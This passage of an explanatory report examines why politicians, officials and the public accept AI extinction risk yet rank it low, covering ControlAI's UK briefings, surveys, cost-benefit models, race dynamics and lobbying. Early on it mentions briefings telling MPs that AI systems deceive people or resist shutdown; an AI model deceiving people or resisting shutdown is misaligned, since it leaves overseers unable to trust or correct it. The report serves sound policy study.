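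A parliamentarian can sign this statement without accepting that AI might cause extinction, because the first part only reports, accurately, what other people have said. The signatures are better evidence of concern about security and support for regulation than of belief in extinction risk. A Labour MP might also sign just to remind a Labour government of its promise.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from ControlAI. One of its advisers, who has given more than 140 briefings, wrote in early 2026 that the staffers and MPs who saw the statement at the start all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The adviser had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently, but found that a background in computing, or a child working in technology, made more difference than party. Many politicians were surprised that AI systems deceive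 people or resist being shut down even though no engineer programmed them to. One interrupted halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The adviser now suggests practical steps much earlier.

These lessons are plausible, but they come from meetings with politicians who accepted an invitation. ControlAI says about 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The typical parliamentarian is probably harder to persuade, since many of those with no interest in AI would have ignored the invitation.

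The fullest assessment of the campaign is by lgonza and a co-author, who call the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. The assessment is not really independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this and publish the figures behind their comparison with eight other campaigns, so readers can test the claim, and the campaign compares less favourably when only MPs are counted.

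| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |

ControlAI's rate would be even lower if counted from September 2024, when its adviser says the briefings started, rather than from December, the date given in the assessment. But the other campaigns had big advantages. Most voters already supported a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and few members had heard of its subject. Matching Zero Hour's pace under those conditions is impressive.

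The effect of the briefings is harder to judge. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, along with a proposed amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI. But AI was also in the news throughout this period, and some signatories might have become concerned without a briefing from ControlAI. The campaign could test this by inviting a random half of the remaining parliamentarians to a briefing now and the rest six months later, then comparing what the two groups said about AI in the meantime.

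The signatures are also poor evidence of what the government thinks, because ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers and peers. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

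## Why do individuals who accept the risk often put other things first?

Most people who see a real chance of human extinction still rank other problems above it, and arguments about the risk barely change their ranking. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern from five studies of the US and Chinese public between 2022 and 2024. Because the participants were members of the public and the questions covered extinction from any cause, with AI as one example, the results are only indirect evidence about how elites view AI risk.

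In the first US study, the median respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before society should make preventing it the very highest priority, and the median answer was 30 percent. In China, the median estimate was 15 percent and the median threshold was 40 percent.

When a separate group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Its position varied more than it would have in random rankings, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

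Some respondents had probably never worked out how they ranked extinction risk against other priorities. In the first US study, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71 percent said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to be the top priority. These answers contradict each other, and at least a third of the sample must have given both.

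### What a 5 percent risk is worth

Suppose a minister accepts a 5 percent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 5 percent of 8 billion, or 400 million. To decide how much to spend on a programme, the minister also needs to know how much of the risk it would remove, because no available programme would remove all of it.

| A $10 billion programme that cuts the risk by | New risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
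|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a thousand | 4.995% | 400,000 | $25,000 |
| One part in a million | 4.999995% | 400 | $25 million |

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). By that standard, the first programme is well worth its cost and the second is not. A charity that could save a child for, say, $5,000 would turn down both. Two people who both put the risk at 5 percent can therefore rank AI very differently among their priorities.

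Jones turns this reasoning into a formula. The share of income worth spending on the risk, divided by the share left for consumption, equals three numbers multiplied together: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. For a rough estimate he assumes that 1 percent more spending would cut the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, that the risk is 1 percent, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption:

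0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

The United States would then be justified in spending about 1.8 percent of national income, or roughly $500 billion a year. If spending were a hundred times less effective, the formula would give about $5 billion for the same risk.

Jones's full model supports spending at least 1 percent of income in most of the cases he tried, without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. But Jones also found cases where the right amount was zero, mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. His main estimate assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that a full year's national income would remove half of that. These assumptions have to be guesses, because nobody has measured how much any AI safety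 programme reduces the chance of extinction.

### When a low priority makes sense

Doubt about the remedies is one of the best reasons to accept the risk and still put other things first. In the first US study by Coleman and colleagues, 92 percent of respondents said humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but "slightly" could mean one part in a thousand or one part in a million.

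Attempts to reduce the risk can also increase it. Safety research might make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, and strict rules might move development to a less careful country. When the expected benefit is one part in a million, even a small chance of doing harm can cancel it.

Many people also distrust the 5 percent figure itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has the records or the precise model needed to calculate such a risk. They conclude that only personal judgement is left, and forecasters' judgements of this risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

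A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent. With one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. So a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk for a whole career, and nobody could tell from the scores.

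But uncertainty alone does not reduce the expected number of deaths. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 9.9 percent should still use the average, 5 percent. Distrust of such estimates justifies a lower figure only if they are probably too high, which they may well be. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* points out that people often give a poorly understood danger something like a 10 percent chance of disaster when they first think about it. If closer study usually lowers such estimates, the estimates for dangers that nobody can study closely will stay too high.

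Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, because they think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a number it cannot justify to them. This is a reason for legislators to be careful, but it doesn't excuse company executives, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

People who reject expected-value reasoning need another rule for making decisions, and that rule may not favour doing less about the risk. Under some versions of the precautionary principle, for example, preventing a catastrophe comes before any ordinary benefit.

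The fact that a disaster may be years away is a weaker reason to put other things first than it sounds. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so a disaster in 2036 counts about nine-tenths as much as one today, and a disaster in 2100 slightly less than half as much. A better argument for waiting is that researchers will know more about dangerous systems once those systems are closer. Field found that 42 percent of respondents, mostly machine learning researchers, thought AGI was too far away to worry about. But laws and research programmes can take years to set up, so waiting is much harder to justify for someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s, as the typical respondent in IST's security survey does.

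Other problems are more certain, and some people think helping those who are suffering now matters more than protecting people in the future. That is a moral view, which evidence about AI cannot disprove. A politician may also prefer a programme whose results voters can see. That preference is less defensible, because voters can almost never see the benefits of preventing a disaster.

Finally, people may believe that the task belongs to someone else. Respondents to a survey by Coleman and colleagues rated how far different groups could reduce the risk of extinction on a seven-point scale, giving governments 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. It is sensible for a nurse who accepts the risk to leave it to the government. The same reasoning does not excuse the people the nurse is relying on, including ministers and the heads of AI laboratories, who can each say that the other is responsible.

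### Large numbers and weak feelings

These reasons could justify giving the risk a low priority, but people may not have set their priorities by weighing such reasons. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, a 2007 article on genocide, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people who would make great efforts to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is one of many. In an experiment Slovic ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. They gave an average of $2.38 when they read about one seven-year-old girl, but $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of people.

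Officials who make budgets have a weakness similar to the one in the donation experiment, though there may be good reasons to treat a small donation differently from a budget. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) showed US federal employees descriptions of invented programmes and asked them the most they would pay for each. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they affected the outcome that ultimately mattered. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports a sample of 192 people from 22 agencies.

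If officials had valued programmes in proportion to their impact, a programme with ten times the impact would have been worth ten times as much to them. In fact it was worth only about twice as much. Members of the public were less sensitive still, valuing it at about 1.6 times as much. If officials judged the two AI programmes in the table the same way, they would value the first at about ten times the second, although it saves a thousand times as many lives. (This stretches the result well beyond the programmes that Toma and Bell tested.)

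Officials responded about 80 percent more strongly to a programme's impact when they saw two programmes side by side, and 60 percent more strongly when a calculator showed the yearly cost per person. The calculator added no new information, so part of the problem must have been that the sums were hard rather than that the officials didn't care.

A second explanation is that nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, so they tend to neglect dangers without any. The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) calls this the "unavailability heuristic" in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. He gives two other reasons for this neglect. People are numb to mass death, and legal threats are weak because a large enough disaster could leave no court to punish anyone. He argues that experts usually worry less than the public about familiar dangers,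 but more about rare catastrophes. He thinks the best case for acting early is that societies cannot learn from such catastrophes by trial and error, though he warns that badly chosen precautions can create new dangers.

Wiener's account fits how people rank extinction better than it fits the probabilities they give. The US public's median of 5 percent is close to the 6 percent that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction. If the lack of examples made people think extinction was nearly impossible, their estimates should be much lower. It seems more likely that people can give a worrying number when asked, but that the number has little effect on them afterwards.

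Campaigners' warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. They propose talking about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health instead, which may win support for regulation without making extinction a higher priority for anyone.

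#### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

People may also give extinction low priority because they see it as just a very large number of deaths. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 and 100 percent dying.

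The first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, but only the second ends humanity's future. People who choose the second step therefore judge extinction "uniquely bad". The table gives the share who chose the second step among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
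|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a far better world | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to forget the long term. Their best evidence is the reminder, which roughly doubled the share in both countries even though it gave participants almost no new information. The promise of a far better world raised the share further, but it also changed what was at stake, so those participants may have been responding to the better future.

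The last column comes from only 28 and 37 people, recruited mostly through effective altruism. They may have joined because they saw extinction as uniquely bad, or come to see it that way after joining.

This result cannot explain the low priority on its own. A 5 percent risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones gives them no weight in his main estimate and still finds that large spending is justified. Valuing future generations would further raise the priority of preventing extinction, but people who ignore them have not miscalculated.

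#### Do better sums change the ranking?

Coleman and colleagues tried to correct people's reasoning. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median probability of extinction they required before making its prevention the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. But when they had to divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare and homelessness, they gave no more to preventing extinction than the other half did.

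In another experiment, some participants took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on expected value. Most learned the method, and 85 percent got at least two of three practice problems right. Their priorities did not change. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell to 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who had not taken the lesson.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people don't derive their priorities from probabilities, which looks right. They also suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but that is less certain because the untreated groups in the two experiments, run two months apart, differed by 1.2 points on the same seven-point scale. One group leaned towards preventing extinction and the other towards present problems. Something about the samples or the earlier questions seems to have affected the answers far more than either lesson did.

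### Careers, blame and the "normal excuse"

People who build AI have more personal reasons to carry on. They may own shares in their company, enjoy the work and have spent years becoming good at it. There is little direct evidence of how much these reasons affect their priorities. They don't seem to lower the estimates of extinction risk that people give in confidence, since researchers in industry and universities had the same median estimate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Money may affect what people do about a risk more than whether they believe in it.

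Some people who accept the risk also justify their work on AI by arguing that someone else would do it if they didn't. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Others go further and argue that a careful company should build advanced AI because less careful ones will otherwise lead. Anthropic describes its work as a bet of this kind.

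The argument can be right, but it depends on numbers that are very hard to estimate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if only careless companies build AGI, and that a careful company could lower it to 18 percent by taking the lead. That would save 160 million expected lives. But if competition from the careful company makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 percentage points, the risk ends up at 21 percent. The people best placed to estimate these effects often work for the company and own part of it.

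The argument is also less useful to an individual engineer than it first appears. If an equally able person would take over the job at once, neither resigning nor staying would do much to reduce the risk, so the engineer can't claim both to be replaceable and to be making AI safer. An unusually careful engineer can claim to be making AI safer, but not to be replaceable.

Others keep quiet because they don't want to look foolish. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large risks. They expect to be called alarmist and blamed for wasting money if nothing happens. Even when someone correctly warns of a 5 percent risk, nothing will happen 19 times out of 20. A civil servant or a young researcher may therefore be safer staying quiet, even when a warning would be better for everyone else.

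### Does fear of catastrophe displace other worries?

Some people who accept the risk deliberately give it low priority because they think focusing on it draws attention away from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee took roughly this position. The committee said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, but that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

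Talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if it causes people to do less about those harms than they otherwise would. The fact that both subjects compete for space in newspapers does not show this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the distraction claim, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that then draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that rapid development then caused the fear.

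Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether fear of catastrophe displaces people's other worries. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All participants were American except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

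Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used that scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

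The one sign of displacement came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The first experiment found that headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. That fits the view in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment.

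These results are good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, which is easier than choosing which one to fund. The experiments also measured answers right after participants saw a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

#### From the public to elites

It is uncertain whether elites would react the same way, but it is reasonable to expect similar reactions. A 2022 analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer covered 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. The two groups' reactions differed detectably in only 19.

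However, Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that many of the experiments hardly affected anyone. After they removed placebo tests and other unsuitable cases, 139 comparisons remained, and only 30 of the treatments clearly affected elites. After they also combined similar treatments, elites and the public differed in 19 of the 30 cases where elites had clearly reacted. Selecting cases with strong effects on elites exaggerates the differences somewhat, but Kertzer's result is still weaker support than it first appears.

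Officials have limited time, even if their worries work exactly like everyone else's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence about individuals, and leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare what committees, regulators and funders worked on before and after extinction became a prominent subject in 2023.

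## What stops institutions from acting on a risk their members accept?

A legislature can fail to act on a danger that most of its members accept as real, because a law needs a place on a crowded agenda, a committee willing to write it, and votes from members who must defend them at the next election. For AI, the largest obstacles are probably rivalry with China and the lack of an agreed remedy. Public indifference matters less than it did a year ago, though in October 2026 only about one in five Americans put AI among the top five issues for Washington.

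### How issues reach the agenda

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to find out why officials took up some subjects and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he argued that three things have to coincide. Officials must see a condition as a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood must favour action. These develop largely independently. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone wants it, and an election can change the mood without making any problem worse. Kingdon called the short period when all three are present a policy window.

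A catastrophe that has not happened is unlikely to open a policy window. Officials mostly notice problems through a crisis, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme, and human extinction would produce none of these in advance. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts inaction for as long as the danger stays hypothetical, however many experts accept it. If a smaller accident or an election does open a window, people with a finished proposal have the advantage, even if it is not the best one.

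Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* describes renewed momentum in Washington in March 2026 for federal AI laws, but no plan for passing them. The White House had given Congress a loose framework, and Republicans disagreed about children's safety online, copyright and data centres. None of these disputes was about catastrophic risk, so Congress could have settled them all without addressing it.

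In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed that policy on many subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes enormously within a few years. Politicians can follow only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to specialists, agencies and companies, who tend to share a favourable view of the thing they oversee. But if its public image turns bad, critics can take their case to other committees, the courts or state governments, and each success attracts more critics.

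Baumgartner and Jones use nuclear power as one of their main examples. In the 1950s, one friendly congressional committee and one agency oversaw it. Critics broke up that arrangement during the 1970s, and after 1978 US utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. The Three Mile Island accident came only in 1979, so attention can turn against a technology before a major accident. Baumgartner and Jones would expect AI catastrophe to get little attention for years and then a great deal, out of proportion to any new evidence, and the response might be hasty.

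Neither theory can predict when the change will come, and both can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Their practical advice differs somewhat. A campaigner who follows Kingdon would draft a bill now, while one who follows Baumgartner and Jones would also look for a committee, court or state where the industry has fewer allies.

### Public concern and voting priorities

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI. When AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said keeping it under human control should be a high priority for the government, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters completed on 5 October, 62 percent feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, and 54 percent thought Congress was not taking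 the risks seriously enough, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

None of those questions required people to choose between AI and other issues. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much priority people give AI, because respondents could pick only five issues for the president and Congress to focus on.

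| Issue | Share who put it in their top five, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 61% |
| Jobs and the economy | 44% |
| Healthcare | 41% |
| AI | 21% |

AI's share rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August and 16 percent in September, so most of the rise came within about two months. That looks like the kind of burst Baumgartner and Jones describe. But AI still ranked well below the subjects that usually decide elections. In Gallup's poll before the November midterms, voters also put familiar subjects first, namely the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

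Even the 21 percent overstates how many people prioritize catastrophe, because a voter could choose AI out of worry about jobs or electricity bills. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, well above the share who feared losing control of it. A candidate can therefore appeal to voters' worries about AI without mentioning extinction. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) names two Democrats who won governorships in 2025 after attacking data centres, Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia.

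Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A worried voter has little reason to change parties over AI, so both parties risk little by delaying, although a party that won people's trust could gain many votes.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Some evidence supports legislators who expect voters not to reward them for preventing a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better in counties that had received more relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but no better in counties that had received more money for preparedness, such as flood protection.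 The finding on preparedness held when any one election was left out.

Spending followed the votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. After adjusting for earlier damage and relief, they found that 1 percent more preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.1 percent. That reduction was worth more than the added spending because damage averaged $16.5 billion a year, about 85 times what the government spent on preparedness.

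They suggest several reasons why voters might behave this way. Relief is often paid to individuals, while a flood barrier is shared by everyone. Television covers rescues but seldom planning. The barrier may not stop a flood until the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody can see the damage it prevented.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that this evidence has given voters an undeserved reputation for undervaluing prevention. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not preferences, and people cannot reward spending they don't know about. In national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found that large majorities wanted more spent on prevention, even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. Local and state ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures.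 The 2,932 adults in one of the surveys were not randomly selected, and it is easier to favour prevention in a survey than to notice it in a budget. But where Gilens and colleagues could compare a poll on a ballot measure with the vote itself, the two matched closely.

Both findings can be true if voters want prevention but seldom learn who provided it. Politicians may make this worse by misjudging what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a new flood barrier.

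AI catastrophe is a harder case than floods. Floods recur, so a mayor can eventually point to a storm that did less harm than the last one. A rule that prevented loss of control of AI would leave no such comparison, and its opponents could say for decades that the danger was never real. Extinction would also leave no chance to provide generous relief, which is how politicians are usually rewarded for acting late.

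### Rivals who might not slow down

Rivalry can make racing look sensible even to a government that fully accepts the risk. Suppose two countries each choose to pace AI development or to race. The chance of a catastrophe that ruins both is 2 percent if both pace, 6 percent if one races and 10 percent if both race. The catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 points, and falling behind as a loss of 6. The table shows one country's expected score.

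| Its choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | −2 | −12 |
| Race, if a lead is worth 6 points | 0 | −10 |
| Race, if a lead is worth 3 points | −3 | −10 |

If a lead is worth 6 points, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both then race and score −10, when they could both have scored −2 by pacing, so an agreement to pace would need penalties to hold. If a lead is worth only 3 points, a country does better by pacing when its rival paces. It should then pace if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so a reliable way to check that the rival is pacing might be enough for an agreement to hold.

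The result also depends on how large the risk is. Doubling all three probabilities would make pacing the better choice in every column, even if the rival raced. Two officials who accept the risk can therefore disagree about racing because one puts it at 10 percent and the other at 20, or because they value a lead differently. A lead is worth little if spies can steal the model, but it could be worth a lot if AI is about to speed up its own development.

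Rivalry with China strongly influences AI policy in Washington. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage. *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (Axios, 2026) describes how, by January 2026, the White House's desire for the leading AI companies to succeed had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate them. The public seems to care less about the rivalry. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important that the government's AI policy focus on competing with China. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances aimed at staying ahead of rivals like China, though this may overstate the preference because few people would tell a pollster they oppose being careful.

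Companies face much the same choice as countries. A government can solve the problem for companies under its authority by binding them all at once, but no authority can do that for the United States and China.

#### Threats to everyone

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to treat threats to all of humanity as security priorities. Scholars use "securitisation" for the process by which leaders persuade others that something threatens their survival and justifies emergency measures. Sears argued that securitising a threat to all of humanity depends on agreement among the great powers, and that they often fail to agree because each thinks first about its security against the others.

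The attempt to control atomic energy after the Second World War is a clear example. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over dangerous atomic work everywhere. It wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Leaders on both sides knew what the weapons could do, but neither would accept a period of weakness, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

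A similar fear that a rival would develop advanced AI first was common at the June 2025 House hearing on AI and China, even among members who worried about losing control of the technology.

Rival states sometimes agree to ban a weapon, as the superpowers did with biological weapons in 1972. They agreed partly because American officials had decided that such weapons were of little military use. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Governments are likely to find advanced AI far more useful than biological weapons, so they would give up more under a ban and have more reason to cheat.

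### Committees, expertise and money

Several congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. Commerce committees oversee consumer products, judiciary committees handle copyright, and armed services committees handle weapons, while a system that escaped human control could concern all of them. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a public affairs firm, told Axios that Congress has limited bandwidth and that AI "became the bucket where everything gets dumped". A bill that covers jobs, children and national security gives more members reasons to support it or object to it.

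Overlapping committee jurisdiction has caused problems in Congress before. The 9/11 Commission complained in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to answer to 88 committees and subcommittees. Congress adopted many of the commission's other recommendations but never properly fixed this problem, because some members would have had to give up power. Baumgartner and Jones would add that overlapping committees also help newcomers, because a critic whom one chairman ignores can try another. It is therefore uncertain how much unclear jurisdiction has delayed action on AI, though it probably explains some of the low confidence in institutions that national security specialists expressed in their survey.

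Legislators also depend on the industry to explain what they are regulating. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies before a new majority cut its funding. In early 2026 a vice president of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Axios that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof". Legislators have good reason to ask the companies, which know the most about their own models. But a company chooses what to explain, and an office without technical staff may not notice what the company left out.

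Governments can hire their own experts, but often only a few. Axios reports that a bill introduced in January 2026 would let the Commerce Department office that controls technology exports appoint 25 technical experts, at competitive pay but within existing federal limits. When Navigator Research asked people which three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies.

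Campaign donations help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. In a 2016 study, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a random selection of offices that the people coming were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made time for the donors three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether meetings changed anyone's vote, but a company whose staff get a meeting can use it to explain the issue to officials.

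Axios notes that AI companies still spend much less on lobbying than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, and suggests that donations and super PACs may achieve more. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The best known in AI, Leading the Future, campaigns against what it sees as excessive regulation. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

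Spending like this can influence politicians it is not aimed at. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, and he lost. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost anyway, but his defeat gave other members a reason to worry about opposing the industry in later votes. Some Democrats have a similar worry about AI. Consultants and advocates told Axios that the party fears losing still more of its support in Silicon Valley, and 11 advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies.

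### Experts who disagree in public

A legislator who wants to wait can always cite an eminent scientist such as LeCun, and most members of Congress can't judge whether LeCun or Hinton is right.

Even a little disagreement can weaken support for regulation. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen tested this in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, published in 2014. Participants who learned that a small minority of scientists doubted an environmental problem were less willing to support a policy to address it. Fossil fuel companies took advantage of this by funding efforts to cast doubt on climate change for decades after most scientists had agreed it was real.

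The disagreement about AI is mostly sincere, which makes waiting for better evidence more respectable. But governments can act without full agreement. In September 1987, they signed the first treaty to limit ozone-destroying chemicals while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

### How governments treated four other dangers

The response to ozone depletion was a great success. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Experts broadly agreed on the danger by the mid-1980s. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol required them to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they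 agreed to stop using them entirely.

The costs of compliance were low. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected them to total about $21 billion for the country over many decades, against benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those estimates, the United States would have gained even if it had acted alone. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. Costs were low partly because companies expected regulation and worked on substitutes. DuPont had stopped this work around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again.

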